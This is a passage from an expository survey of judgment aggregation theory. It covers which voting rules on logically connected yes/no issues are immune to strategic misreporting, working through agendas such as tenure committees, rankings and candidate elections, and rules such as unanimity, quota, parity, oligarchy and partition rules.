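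Nehring and Puppe also proved the converse, that every agenda that is not path-connected has a non-dictatorial rule meeting all four conditions. Dokow and Holzman construct such a rule by dividing the answers into two sets, $A$ and $B$, so that no answer in $A$ conditionally entails one in $B$. If both answers on an issue are in $A$, voter 1 decides it, and if both are in $B$, voter 2 does. If one answer is in $A$ and its opposite is in $B$, the group adopts the answer in $A$ unless everyone votes against it.

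### Agendas that allow majority voting

If the issues are unconnected, every combination of answers is feasible, so the group can use any independent and monotone method on each issue. It could decide one issue by majority and another by a two-thirds quota.

Majority voting also works, for an odd number of voters, on any agenda whose minimal infeasible combinations all have size two, because any two majorities share a voter. Nehring and Puppe proved that issue-wise majority is always consistent only on these agendas. For example, a council might vote on whether a tax should be at least 1%, at least 2% and at least 3%. The feasible judgments are 000, 100, 110 and 111, and the only inconsistency is to accept a higher threshold while rejecting a lower one. Issue-wise majority then picks the median of the members' preferred rates.

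Whether an agenda belongs to this class depends on how the group words its questions. Nehring and Puppe give an example with rankings that allow ties, in which voters judge sets of alternatives instead of comparing alternatives in pairs. For each set, voters say whether it is a *bottom group*, meaning that it consists of some alternative and everything ranked no higher. The ranking $abc$, for example, has the bottom groups $\{c\}$, $\{b,c\}$ and $\{a,b,c\}$. The bottom groups of a ranking are always nested, and any nested family that includes the full set defines a ranking. All minimal infeasible combinations therefore have size two, and majority voting is consistent.

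In Condorcet's paradox, with the rankings $abc$, $bca$ and $cab$, no two voters share a proper bottom group. The majority therefore rejects every proper bottom group, and under this method the group ranks the three alternatives equal. If voter 1 reports $cab$ instead of $abc$, the group's ranking becomes $cab$. This gains her none of her true bottom groups, so it is not a partial manipulation on the new agenda. But the group now ranks $a$ above $b$, as she does, so she has gained by lying if she cares about that comparison. Nehring and Puppe leave it to the reader to judge whether the method solves Arrow's problem.

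### Agendas that allow quotas or vetoes

Some agendas rule out majority voting but allow anonymous rules that favour one answer over its opposite. Suppose nine voters choose among four candidates and must elect at least two. The minimal infeasible combinations are the sets of three noes, so the quota condition requires more than two thirds of the votes, or at least seven, to reject a candidate. Each voter can reject at most two candidates, so there are at most 18 noes, fewer than the 21 needed to reject three.

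The tenure agenda leaves much less choice when the university's rule is fixed. Let $t$, $r$ and $c$ be the numbers of yes votes needed for teaching, research and tenure. If exactly $c$ members vote for tenure and nobody else thinks the lecturer a good teacher, the group must accept teaching on those $c$ votes, so $t \le c$. If $t$ members accept teaching and $r$ accept research, as few as $t + r - n$ may accept both. Only those members favour tenure, but the group must grant it, so $c \le t + r - n$. The two inequalities give $r \ge n$, and the same argument with teaching and research swapped gives $t \ge n$. All three quotas must therefore equal $n$.

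The only anonymous rule that passes the test on this agenda is thus the *unanimity rule*, under which the group says yes to an issue only if everyone does. It is consistent because everyone favours tenure exactly when everyone accepts both premises. Dokow and Holzman's construction gives the same rule, since on this agenda a no never conditionally entails a yes. They also found that every independent rule that follows unanimous votes here requires unanimity within a fixed set of voters, which may be all of them, and ignores the rest.

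The rule gives each member a veto. On the original votes, 111, 100 and 010, the committee decides 000, so it finds the lecturer good at neither teaching nor research, although two of the three members voted yes on each. No member can lie to bring the result on an issue into line with their own view, but a member who votes no on teaching makes the result no on both teaching and tenure, however the others vote.

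Nehring and Puppe showed more generally that an agenda has anonymous immune rules for every number of voters if and only if it has a feasible judgment that shares at most one answer with each minimal infeasible combination. The group can use that judgment as the default and depart from it on an issue only when every voter rejects the default answer. For the tenure agenda, the default is 000. If a regulation requires a department to hire at least as many women as men, the default can be to hire all the women and none of the men.

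The default can produce odd results. In Dietrich and List's climate example, the issues are high greenhouse gas concentrations, the conditional and an ice-free Arctic, and the default is 011. When the experts vote 111, 100 and 010, the outcome is 011, which none of them submitted. The panel forecasts an ice-free Arctic although two of its three members reject that forecast.

Nehring and Puppe (2005), in *The Structure of Strategy-Proof Social Choice Part II*, warn that immune rules may be "almost dictatorial" even on agendas that are not path-connected. Suppose a committee must appoint at least one of four candidates, and at most one of the three economists among them. Every immune, responsive and consistent rule gives one voter complete control over the decisions on the economists. The other voters can influence only the decision on the fourth candidate, for example under a rule that appoints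 her if anyone votes for her. Nehring and Puppe proved that if an agenda allows an immune rule under which nobody has sole control of any issue, it also allows an anonymous immune rule.

### Agendas that allow only dictators

Suppose the tenure committee also votes on the university's rule. If the lecturer is good at research, then for a member who accepts the rule, "good teacher" entails "tenure" and "not a good teacher" entails "no tenure". For a member who rejects the rule, each entails the opposite decision. Granting tenure entails accepting the rule if the lecturer is good at both teaching and research, and rejecting it otherwise. Chains of such entailments link every proposition on the agenda to every other, which makes the agenda path-connected, so only dictators pass the test.

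This result depends on what it means to reject the rule. In ordinary propositional logic, a member who rejects "tenure if and only if good at both" must think that this lecturer is a counterexample. She can't consistently reject the rule in general while judging that this lecturer is bad at both and doesn't deserve tenure. Dietrich and List note that if the rule is read as a claim about hypothetical cases too, her position becomes consistent, the agenda has more feasible judgments, and the dictatorship theorem no longer applies to it.

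A committee can reach the same impasse when the rules are fixed. Suppose the university also renews the contract of anyone who is good at teaching or research. With the issues in the order teaching, research, tenure, renewal, the feasible set is $\{0000, 0101, 1001, 1111\}$. A lecturer who is renewed but is not a good teacher must be a good researcher, so a no on one issue can lead to a yes on another. Dokow and Holzman used this feasible set as an example of an agenda that allows only dictators.

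When three alternatives are ranked through the issues "$a$ over $b$", "$b$ over $c$" and "$c$ over $a$", the minimal infeasible combinations are 111 and 000. Each yes therefore conditionally entails a no on each of the other two issues, and each no conditionally entails a yes on each of them. One chain runs from yes on "$a$ over $b$" to no on "$b$ over $c$", to yes on "$c$ over $a$", and to no on "$a$ over $b$". With more alternatives, the chains for different triples connect through shared pairs. Dietrich and List (2005), in *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, derived Arrow's theorem for strict rankings from a theorem on judgments in this way. The result resembles the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, but it concerns rules that return a full group ranking instead of a winner.

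Nehring and Puppe's 2005 paper presents agendas geometrically. Each feasible judgment is a point, and two points are joined if no other feasible judgment lies between them. The tax agenda becomes a line. The six rankings of three alternatives form a ring, $abc$, $acb$, $cab$, $cba$, $bca$, $bac$ and back to $abc$, in which each step swaps two adjacent alternatives. A group ranking three alternatives therefore faces the same problem as a town choosing among six sites on a ring road for a fire station that residents want near them. In both cases, only a dictatorship is immune to manipulation.

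Electing exactly two of four candidates also belongs here. Three candidates cannot all be elected or all be rejected, so a yes can entail a no and a no can entail a yes. The same holds for any committee chosen from at least three candidates if its minimum size is above zero and its maximum size is below the number of candidates.

Nagai and Ono (2026), in *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments*, study agendas on which members vote only on what is necessary or possible, never on plain facts. One of their agendas builds every issue from a single proposition $p$ and the operator "necessarily", yet its issues are still strongly connected. For example, suppose there are four possible situations in a ring, and each issue asks whether $p$ holds in both situations of a neighbouring pair. A voter who says yes to two opposite pairs must then say yes to every issue. They prove that a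 rule must be a dictatorship if it follows unanimous votes and treats each proposition and its negation alike.

This result depends on the requirement of equal treatment. Without that requirement, the unanimity rule works on that agenda, because the group can judge $p$ true exactly when every voter does.

| Agenda | Immune rules that are consistent, complete and responsive |
|---|---|
| Unconnected issues | majority, or any quotas |
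| Tax thresholds | majority, among others |
| At least two of four candidates | more than two thirds to reject, among others |
| Tenure, rule fixed | unanimity rule is the only anonymous one |
| At least one of four candidates, at most one of three economists | one voter controls the economists |
| Tenure, rule put to the vote | dictatorship only |
| Tenure and renewal, rules fixed | dictatorship only |
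| Exactly two of four candidates | dictatorship only |
| Ranking three or more alternatives | dictatorship only |

### Parity rules and independence without monotonicity

Arrow's theorem assumes independence and respect for unanimous votes but not monotonicity. Without monotonicity, some path-connected agendas allow rules that are not dictatorships. Suppose a group votes on $p$, on $q$ and on whether exactly one of them is true. The feasible set is

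$$X = \{000,\ 011,\ 101,\ 110\},$$

the vectors with an even number of 1s. Under the *parity rule*, an odd number of voters take part and the group says yes to an issue if the number of yes votes on it is odd.

The rule is anonymous and independent, and it follows unanimous votes because the number of voters is odd. It is also consistent. Each voter says yes to an even number of issues, so the total number of yes votes is even. The number of issues with an odd total must then be even, so the group also says yes to an even number of issues.

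But the rule is easy to manipulate. If the ballots are 101, 101 and 000, the totals are 2, 0 and 2, and the outcome is 000. Voter 1 can report 000 instead, which makes the totals 1, 0 and 1 and the outcome 101, her true judgment. She gains two issues and loses none, so this is a full manipulation.

Any voter who dislikes the outcome of an honest vote can get exactly her own judgment by submitting that outcome as her ballot, provided the other ballots stay the same. Let $s$ be the sum of the other ballots modulo 2. The honest outcome is $z = x^i + s$, and submitting $z$ gives $z + s = x^i + s + s = x^i$. If voters 1 and 2 both do this in the example, all three ballots are 000 and the outcome is 000 again.

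Dokow and Holzman identified the agendas where this happens. A feasible set is *affine* if, whenever $x$, $y$ and $z$ are feasible, so is their sum modulo 2. The sum of any odd number of feasible judgments is then also feasible, so parity rules are consistent. Dokow and Holzman proved that every independent rule that follows unanimous votes is a dictatorship, for any number of voters, if and only if the agenda is path-connected and not affine. On a path-connected affine agenda, the only such rules are parity rules applied to a fixed odd-sized set of voters, which may include everyone.

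Non-affineness restores monotonicity. On a path-connected agenda that is not affine, some minimal infeasible combination becomes feasible when a voter reverses two of its answers, say $a_1$ and $a_2$. Suppose that $S$ is winning but a set $T$ containing it is not. Let the members of $S$ reject only $a_2$, let the other members of $T$ reject both, and let those outside $T$ reject only $a_1$. All these judgments are feasible. The group accepts $a_1$ because $S$ is winning, accepts $a_2$ because $T$ is not, and accepts the rest unanimously, so it adopts the infeasible combination. Any set containing a winning set must therefore be winning. The argument fails on the agenda with "exactly one of $p$ and $q$" because reversing two answers in an infeasible vector such as 100 always gives another infeasible vector.

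Affine agendas are rare. They arise exactly when the group can express its propositions using only negation and "if and only if". The number of judgments in an affine set must be a power of two, so the rankings of $k \ge 3$ alternatives never form one, because their number, $k!$, is divisible by three. The extra condition makes no difference for immunity to partial manipulation, because an immune rule is monotone, and path-connectedness alone forces a monotone rule to be a dictatorship.

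### Judgments with many values

In their 2026 article, Dietrich and List extend these results to issues with many possible values, where a manipulation is a false report that moves the group's value towards the voter's own. Immunity again requires independence, along with two conditions that replace monotonicity:

- the group's value on an issue doesn't change when a voter's value moves closer to it;
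- if a voter who agrees with the group changes her value, the group's value doesn't move further in that direction than hers does.

Averaging violates the condition about moving closer. In the earlier example with estimates of 10, 20 and 30, the average falls from 20 to about 18.3 when the third expert lowers her estimate to 25.

*Quantile rules* satisfy all three conditions. Such a rule lists the estimates in ascending order and always picks the one at a fixed position, such as the lowest, the median or the fourth of five. Suppose the estimates are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 and the group takes the fourth, 40. The expert who believes 50 cannot raise the result by reporting more, and reporting less than 40 would lower it. On yes/no issues, with yes coded as 1 and no as 0, picking the lowest value is the unanimity rule, since the result is yes only if everyone says yes.

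Quantile rules can give inconsistent results when several quantities are connected. Dietrich and List imagine three experts who estimate a country's productivity per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the other two.

| | Productivity (thousand euros) | Workers (million) | GDP (billion euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 | 25 | 2900 |
| Expert 2 | 87 | 39 | 3393 |
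| Expert 3 | 106 | 26 | 2756 |
| Median | 106 | 26 | 2900 |

The median productivity and workforce imply a GDP of 2756 billion, not 2900 billion. Picking the lowest value on each issue is consistent for the tenure committee but also fails here, because 87 thousand times 25 million is 2175 billion, while the lowest GDP estimate is 2756 billion.

Dietrich and List prove an impossibility theorem for all problems of this sort. If some minimal infeasible combination involves more than two issues, no immune rule can accept every profile of consistent judgments, always return a consistent judgment, be anonymous and be *pairwise neutral*. Pairwise neutrality means that when a group splits between two judgments and one wins with a certain set of supporters, the other must win when it has the same supporters.

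This theorem requires weaker connections between the issues than the dictatorship theorem for yes/no issues, but it places stronger conditions on the rule. It covers the tenure agenda with the university's rule fixed, even though that agenda is not path-connected. The unanimity rule escapes the theorem there only because it is not pairwise neutral. One member who submits 000 defeats two who submit 111, but one who submits 111 can't defeat two who submit 000. The theorem does not settle whether a similarly lopsided rule could work for the GDP panel. Dietrich and List regard anonymity, pairwise neutrality and consistency as conditions many committees would refuse to give up.

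## Keeping the strictest test by relaxing completeness, consistency or the range of votes

Any independent and monotone rule is immune to partial manipulation, even if it leaves some issues undecided or sometimes returns an infeasible judgment. On path-connected agendas, where the dictatorship theorem allows only dictatorships, a group can therefore keep full immunity without a dictator if it no longer requires the rule to be complete, consistent, or defined for every profile.

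### Leaving issues undecided

When a group may leave issues open, the definition of a gain has to change slightly. Dietrich and List treat yes and no on an issue as separate propositions, and the group may accept or not accept each one. A voter then gains if the group starts accepting an answer she holds, or stops accepting one she rejects.

Conclusion-based voting still passes the strictest test, since a member who misreports her view on tenure only helps the other side. Dietrich and List think the rule may be acceptable when the committee doesn't have to judge the premises. That could be true of a committee that only has to appoint someone, but a court usually has to give reasons.

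The missing answers also cause a logical problem, because a committee that grants tenure has implicitly accepted both premises. If it records those implied answers, the rule is no longer immune to manipulation. Suppose the votes are 111, 100 and 000. Tenure fails and the committee takes no view on teaching. If member 2 reports 111 instead of 100, the committee grants tenure and records that the lecturer is a good teacher. The outcome now matches her view on teaching, though it no longer matches her view on tenure.

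A *supermajority rule* lets the group vote on everything. It adopts an answer, yes or no, only if at least $m$ of the $n$ voters support it, and otherwise leaves the issue open. Let $z$ be the size of the largest minimal infeasible combination on the agenda. Dietrich and List show that the rule is always consistent if and only if

$$m > n - \frac{n}{z}.$$

This is the previous section's quota condition, which becomes $z(n-m) < n$ when every answer has the same quota $m$. The counting argument behind it still holds if the group leaves some issues open.

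When $z = 2$, the bound is an ordinary majority. On the tenure agenda, $z = 3$, so a committee of nine needs at least seven votes.

| Ballots of the nine members | Yes votes on teaching, research, tenure | Outcome if six votes suffice | Outcome if seven are necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| three 111, three 100, three 010 | 6, 6, 3 | yes, yes, no | all three undecided |
| five 111, two 100, two 010 | 7, 7, 5 | yes, yes, undecided | yes, yes, undecided |

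In the first profile, a threshold of six produces the infeasible judgment 110. A threshold of seven avoids this, but the committee decides nothing.

In the second profile the committee finds the lecturer good at teaching and at research and takes no position on tenure. This is consistent, since the committee could still add a yes on tenure, but it fails to draw a conclusion that its own answers entail. A rule that always accepts whatever its accepted answers entail is *deductively closed*. Dietrich and List (2007), in *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules*, worked out which thresholds guarantee this. If $q_a$ is the number of votes that answer $a$ needs, the condition is

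$$\sum_{a \in C \setminus \{b\}} q_a - q_{\neg b} \ge n(|C| - 2)$$

for every minimal infeasible combination $C$ and every answer $b$ in it, where $\neg b$ is the opposite of $b$. If every answer has the same threshold $m$, the left side is $(|C|-2)m$. Any combination of three or more answers then forces $m = n$. A supermajority short of unanimity is therefore never deductively closed on the tenure agenda.

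The gap matters once the university has to act. If it treats an undecided tenure case as a refusal, the second profile again leads to 110, with two favourable findings but no tenure for the lecturer.

The threshold also rises with the complexity of the agenda. When a group ranks $k$ alternatives in pairwise votes, $z = k$, because removing any one comparison from a cycle through all the alternatives leaves a consistent chain. With nine voters, each comparison needs seven votes if there are three alternatives, eight if there are five, and all nine if there are nine or more.

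### From one dictator to several oligarchs

The logician Peter Gärdenfors called completeness a "strong and unnatural assumption", since neither people nor groups need a view on everything. But he also found that dropping it still leaves power concentrated. Later results made this precise. Dokow and Holzman (2010), in *Aggregation of binary evaluations with abstentions*, showed that if an agenda's structure forces a dictator when everyone must answer every question, it forces an *oligarchy* when abstentions are allowed. Dietrich and List (2006), in *Judgment aggregation without full rationality*, independently proved a closely related theorem in which only the group may abstain.

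A rule is an oligarchy if there is a fixed set of voters $M$ such that the group accepts an answer exactly when everyone in $M$ accepts it. If members of $M$ disagree on a question, the group has no view on it. Dietrich and List prove that, on a path-connected agenda, a rule must be an oligarchy if it is monotone, independent and deductively closed, accepts every profile and follows unanimous votes. The theorem doesn't assume consistency, and monotonicity can be dropped if the agenda is also non-affine.

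The proof follows that of the dictatorship theorem until the last step. The earlier proof used a profile to show that two winning sets have a winning overlap. In that profile, the group accepts everything in the minimal infeasible combination except possibly $a_1$, which only the voters in the overlap reject. By deductive closure the group must accept the opposite of $a_1$, so the overlap is winning here too.

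So the set $M$ of voters who belong to every winning set is itself winning, as before. The step from $M$ to a single dictator $d$ relied on completeness, because it assumed that $d$ alone wins whenever all the other voters together do not. When the group may abstain, it can happen that neither $d$ nor the others win, so the argument no longer shows that $M$ has only one member.

If the rule must treat all voters alike, $M$ contains everyone, so a single dissenter leaves an issue open. The unanimity rule on the tenure agenda instead defaults to no when voters disagree. If three oligarchs vote 111, 100 and 010, the committee accepts no answer on any issue, and this empty judgment counts as deductively closed.

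The tenure agenda with the university's rule fixed is not path-connected, so this theorem doesn't apply to it. But Dietrich and List show that oligarchies are still the only possible rules for this agenda if the committee must use the same method for every answer, yes or no. Supermajority rules avoid this result only because they are not deductively closed.

### Restricting the votes that can occur

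A group can also keep complete and consistent answers if certain combinations of ballots never arise. The best-known condition of this kind is List's *unidimensional alignment*. A combination of ballots satisfies it if the voters can be placed in a single left-to-right order in which, on every issue, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. The yes side may be the left on one issue and the right on another.

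Suppose five members of the tenure committee line up from the strictest to the most lenient.

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 | Member 5 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Research | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tenure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

On each issue, the larger side starts at one end of the line and contains more than half the members, so it includes the middle member. The majority's judgment is therefore member 3's, 100, which is feasible because a member holds it. With an even number of voters, any strict majority includes both middle members, so the accepted answers are still consistent, although ties may leave issues open.

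On the tax agenda from the previous section, every profile is aligned, since the members can line up by their preferred rate. On the tenure agenda, a profile is aligned exactly when at least one of the judgments 111, 100 and 010 is missing from the ballots. If all three occur, the supporters of tenure must stand at one end, so the supporters of teaching and the supporters of research cannot both stand together at an end.

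That condition is harder to meet in larger groups. If each member is equally likely to hold any of the four feasible judgments, independently of the others, about 91% of three-member profiles are aligned but only about 22% of nine-member profiles are. Alignment is not necessary for a consistent majority, since the ballots 111, 111, 111, 100 and 010 are not aligned but their majority judgment, 111, is consistent.

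Dietrich and List mention a hypothesis from the study of deliberative democracy that discussion may lead members to see a problem along one shared dimension, even if they still disagree about the answer. Some authors call this a "meta-consensus". In the tenure case, members would only need to agree that the lecturer's research is weaker than the teaching, and to judge both by similar standards. Nobody would then submit 010, though members could still disagree about whether the research or the teaching was good enough. This seems plausible when the issues are more or less demanding versions of one question, but much less so when members see different flaws, as those who vote 100 and 010 do.

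Issue-wise majority remains immune to manipulation on aligned profiles because it is still independent and monotone. But a member can break the alignment by misreporting. If member 2 in the table reports 010 instead of 100, teaching and research each get three votes and tenure gets two, so the majority is 110. No issue changes in her favor, and the committee agrees with her on fewer issues than before. But 110 is not a usable decision, so whether her lie benefits her depends on what the committee does next.

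### Tolerating rare inconsistencies

Perhaps a group could accept an infeasible outcome if it almost never occurred. Measuring how often it occurs requires a probability for each profile. The usual assumption, *impartial culture*, is that every voter independently picks a feasible judgment with equal probability. On the tenure agenda, issue-wise majority is then infeasible on about 9% of profiles with three voters, 20% with nine, and close to 25% in very large groups. In a large group, the majorities on teaching and research are independent coin flips, so both are positive about a quarter of the time, while tenure, which each member supports with probability one quarter, almost never gets a majority.

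The question is whether another independent rule does much better. Nehama (2010), in *Approximate Judgement Aggregation*, defined the *inconsistency index* of a rule as the probability that its outcome is infeasible, and the distance between two rules as the probability that their outcomes differ. For an agenda with two premises and their conjunction, such as the tenure agenda, Nehama proved that an independent rule with inconsistency index at most $\varepsilon$ lies within

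$$10\,(n^2 \varepsilon)^{1/5}$$

of an independent rule that is always consistent. The bound weakens as the number of voters grows, and it is weak to begin with. To guarantee a distance below 10% with nine voters, $\varepsilon$ must be below about one in 800 billion. Nine voters have only 262,144 profiles, so a rule that meets this condition never fails at all.

Nehama also covered rules that are only approximately independent, and the same kind of bound applies to them. This matters for manipulation because one might hope to distribute power more fairly by allowing a few opportunities to lie and a few infeasible outcomes.

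The dependence on $n$ left open whether large electorates had better options. Filmus, Lifshitz and colleagues (2019), in *AND Testing and Robust Judgement Aggregation*, showed that they do not. For every tolerance $\delta > 0$ there is an error rate $\varepsilon > 0$, the same for any number of voters, such that an independent rule on the tenure agenda with inconsistency index at most $\varepsilon$ must fit one of two descriptions:

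- the group says no to tenure and to at least one of the premises, except with probability at most $\delta$ on each;
- there is a fixed set $T$ of voters such that, on each issue, the group says yes exactly when everyone in $T$ does, except with probability at most $\delta$.

The second description allows less sharing of power than it seems to. If votes are uniformly random, each member accepts a given premise with probability one half, so all $t$ members of $T$ accept it with probability $2^{-t}$. If the group is to accept each premise at least a tenth of the time, and $\delta$ is small, $T$ can have at most three members, even in a university senate of a hundred people.

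The theorem gives little indication of how small $\varepsilon$ has to be. In the general form of the underlying problem, the permitted error shrinks doubly exponentially as the tolerance decreases, although Filmus and colleagues suspect that the true dependence is much milder.

Chase, Filmus and colleagues (2021), in *Approximate Polymorphisms*, extended the result to agendas whose conclusion is any fixed function of the premises, for rules that apply the same function to the votes on every issue. They found an exception that seems to offer a way around the result. Suppose the third issue is whether to *refuse* tenure, so that the right answer is yes unless the lecturer is good at both teaching and research. If the committee must use the same function on every issue, only dictatorships are then exactly consistent.

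But with random votes, about half the members say yes on a premise and about three quarters say yes on refusal, so the number of yes votes nearly always shows whether the issue is a premise or refusal. The rule can therefore require a yes from both voter 1 and voter 2 when at most 60% of members say yes, and from only one of them when more than 60% do. In a large group, this rule is almost always consistent and is not close to any dictatorship. It is still a two-member oligarchy, because refusing tenure when either of them wants to is the same as granting it only when both do.

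Their paper also gives a sharper limit for the tenure agenda. A single function applied to all three issues can be consistent on up to about 81.5% of profiles without favouring one answer or correlating noticeably with the votes of a few people. A large committee that wants to avoid both must therefore accept infeasible outcomes on nearly a fifth of profiles, not far below the quarter under issue-wise majority.

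Alekseev and Filmus (2025), in *Approximate Polymorphisms of Predicates*, settled the general yes/no case, which Nehama had left open. They proved that, on any agenda, an independent rule that is consistent on nearly all profiles is close, issue by issue, to an independent rule that is consistent on all of them. Voters must still choose independently from a common distribution, but it can be any distribution that gives every feasible judgment a positive probability. The error rate again does not depend on the number of voters. In their proof, the error rate shrinks as fast as a tower of exponentials, $2^{2^{2^{\cdots}}}$, grows, but they conjecture that the best possible relation between error rate and closeness is polynomial or even linear.

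A rule can be close to a consistent rule without being close to a dictatorship, because a rule that ignores the voters is consistent. Filmus (2026), in *Classification aggregation*, uses this to build a nearly consistent rule that isn't close to a dictatorship, for groups that sort objects into categories, none of which may stay empty. The rule follows every unanimous vote on an object and otherwise returns a classification fixed in advance.

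The same idea works for rankings. Suppose the group ranks three alternatives $abc$, except that it reverses any pair on which every voter disagrees with that order. This rule is anonymous, independent and monotone, so it is immune to partial manipulation, and it follows unanimous votes. It produces a cycle only when everyone ranks $c$ above $a$, at least one voter ranks $a$ above $b$, and at least one ranks $b$ above $c$. With nine voters who choose rankings at random, that happens on about one profile in 540. Exact consistency would leave only dictators on this agenda, but allowing this rare error lets the group have a rule with all of these properties.

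But it produces a ranking other than $abc$ on fewer than six profiles in a thousand, so the votes hardly matter. Filmus therefore has to exclude rules that are nearly constant on some object. Any remaining independent rule that nearly always fills every category is close to copying one person's classification, possibly with the categories relabelled. The one exception is sorting two objects into two categories.

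The error is rare only because random voters are almost never unanimous. Nehama calls the uniform distribution "certainly unrealistic" and defends it as a way to prove lower bounds on inconsistency. These bounds carry over, in weaker form, to any distribution that gives each profile at least some fixed fraction of its uniform probability. A low failure rate under the uniform distribution is a poor reason to trust a rule. If all nine voters think $c$ is better than $a$ and otherwise rank at random, the default rule returns a cycle about 95% of the time.

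## Rules that assign issues to voters or decide them in a fixed order

On a path-connected agenda, a group that wants a feasible answer to every issue, whatever the ballots, must accept either a dictator or some partial manipulation. On every agenda, though, some rules without a dictator prevent full manipulation, in which a voter gains at least one issue by lying and loses none. The simplest of these rules settle the issues one at a time.

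### One owner for each issue

Dokow and Falik divide the issues among the voters. Each issue has one owner, and a voter may own several issues or none. The group goes through the issues in a fixed order and adopts the owner's answer on each if some feasible judgment contains both that answer and the group's earlier ones. Otherwise, it adopts the opposite answer.

This *partition rule* always returns a feasible judgment. As long as the group's answers so far all belong to one feasible judgment, that judgment also answers the next issue, so at least one of the two possible answers is still allowed.

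The rule is also immune to full manipulation on every agenda. Suppose a voter's lie changes the outcome, and let $j$ be the first issue, in the order of decision, on which it changes. The group's answers before $j$ are the same with and without the lie. They must leave both answers open on $j$, since otherwise the group would adopt the same answer on $j$ both times. The group therefore follows the owner of $j$ both times, so the owner's reported answer must have changed, and the owner is the liar. Her lie changes the group's answer on $j$ from her true answer to the opposite. She loses that issue, so the lie is not a full manipulation.

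For example, a rule for ranking three alternatives could assign the issue "$a$ over $b$" to voter 1, "$b$ over $c$" to voter 2 and "$c$ over $a$" to voter 3.

| Ballots | Owners' answers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 110, 011, 101 | 1, 1, 1 | 110 |
| 110, 001, 101 | 1, 0, 1 | 101 |
| 101, 011, 101 | 1, 1, 1 | 110 |

The ballots in the top row are those of Condorcet's paradox. The group follows voters 1 and 2 on their assigned issues and then has to rank $a$ over $c$ to avoid a cycle, which overrules voter 3. In the middle row, voter 2 truly holds 011 but reports 001. The group now ranks $c$ over $a$, as she wants, but also $c$ over $b$, which she doesn't want. This partial manipulation benefits her if she cares more about the ranking of $c$ and $a$ than that of $c$ and $b$.

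On this agenda, a voter who cares only about how many issues are decided her way never gains by lying. Any answers to the first two issues are compatible, so the voters assigned those issues always decide them. If a voter's lie changes the outcome, she loses an issue, and the only one she can gain is the third.

Other agendas do allow Hamming manipulation. This happens if the committee also votes on a permanent office for anyone with tenure, and member 1 decides teaching while member 3 decides research. Member 3's denial of research then has the same effect as under premise-based voting and again brings the outcome one issue closer to her judgment.

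A more serious defect is that the partition rule can override a unanimous preference. In the bottom row of the table, all three voters prefer $c$ to $a$, but the group ranks $a$ over $c$ because the owners' answers on the first two issues force this ranking. This is hard to avoid. Amartya Sen's "liberal paradox" of 1970 proved that a group ranking alternatives cannot always let two people each decide one pair and also respect every unanimous preference. The partition rule keeps the owners' rights, so it cannot guarantee unanimity.

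A partition rule may suit a group whose members have separate areas of expertise. But with $m$ issues, at most $m$ voters have any influence, however large the group is. If a senate of a hundred people decides a tenure case in the order teaching, research, tenure, only two people have any influence, because the answers on teaching and research settle tenure.

### A dictator with one exception

Dokow and Falik single out an extreme case, which they call *almost dictatorial*. Voter 1 owns every issue except the last, and voter 2 owns the last:

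$$f(\mathbf{x}) = \begin{cases} (x^1_1, \dots, x^1_{m-1}, x^2_m) & \text{if this is feasible,} \\ x^1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In the ranking of three alternatives, with "$c$ over $a$" as the last issue, voter 2 decides the order of $a$ and $c$ whenever they are neighbours in voter 1's ranking. If voter 1 submits $acb$ and voter 2 prefers $c$ to $a$, the group's ranking is $cab$. If voter 1 submits $abc$, the group's ranking is $abc$ whatever voter 2 submits. Unlike other partition rules, this one always follows a unanimous vote, because every answer the group adopts is one that voter 1 or voter 2 gave.

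The rule is immune to weighted Hamming manipulation if no issue has a smaller weight than the last. Voter 2 affects only the last issue, and lying about it can only move the group away from the answer voter 2 wants. When everyone votes honestly, voter 1 can disagree with the outcome only on the last issue. To change that answer, she has to give up her preferred answer on at least one issue she decides, which weighs at least as much. In the example, a voter 1 who believes $acb$ can restore $a$ over $c$ by submitting $abc$, but then the group also ranks $b$ over $c$, which she disagrees with. She does not benefit if she cares at least as much about the order of $b$ and $c$ as about the order of $a$ and $c$.

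Dokow and Falik conclude that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem has no analogue for weighted Hamming manipulation. Because the ranking agenda is path-connected, only dictatorships are immune to partial manipulation there. This rule is not a dictatorship, but it meets the weaker requirement of immunity to weighted Hamming manipulation.

Their example doesn't avoid a dictator on every agenda. Voter 2 has influence only if two feasible judgments differ on the last issue alone. When a group elects exactly two of four candidates, no two feasible judgments differ on only one issue, so voter 1 is a dictator.

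A variant solves this problem on any agenda with at least three feasible judgments. Let $a$ and $b$ be a closest pair of feasible judgments, measured by weighted distance. The group adopts voter 1's ballot unless it is $a$ or $b$. In that case, the group adopts whichever of the two is nearer to voter 2's ballot, with ties going to $a$. Suppose voter 1 truly holds $a$ and the group adopts $b$. Reporting $b$ would not change the outcome, and reporting any other judgment would make the group adopt that judgment, which is at least as far from $a$ as $b$ is. Voter 2 can only choose between $a$ and $b$, and an honest ballot selects the one nearer to voter 2's true judgment.

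A theorem showing that only dictatorships, or no rules at all, pass the weighted Hamming test therefore needs a further condition, such as anonymity. The near-dictatorial rules have little practical appeal because they ignore all but two voters, and the second of these rarely matters.

### Majority votes in a fixed order

The argument about the first changed issue doesn't depend on issues having a single owner. The group can instead decide each issue by majority vote, again in a fixed order, adopting the majority's answer unless its earlier answers rule that out. With an odd number of voters, this *fixed-order majority rule* is anonymous, consistent and complete. It returns the issue-wise majority whenever that is feasible.

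It is immune to full manipulation on every agenda. Again let $j$ be the first issue on which a lie changes the outcome. Both answers on $j$ were open, so the votes on $j$ decided it both times. Only the liar's vote on $j$ changed, and switching a vote never moves the majority in the opposite direction. Her lie therefore changed the group's decision on $j$ from her true judgment to the opposite one.

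The proof requires only that the voting method on each issue be monotone. The group could use a majority on one issue and a two-thirds quota on another, and its earlier answers could determine which issue comes next.

The proof also shows that a voter cannot gain by lying if each issue matters more to her than all those decided later put together, because the issue she loses by lying outweighs anything she might gain afterwards. With four issues, weights proportional to 8, 4, 2 and 1 describe such a voter. The rule is strategy-proof for a group in which everyone has such priorities, even if they disagree completely about the answers.

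A voter with different priorities may gain by lying. Only the first issue is certain to be safe from partial manipulation, because its outcome depends on the votes on that issue alone.

### How the order can decide the outcome

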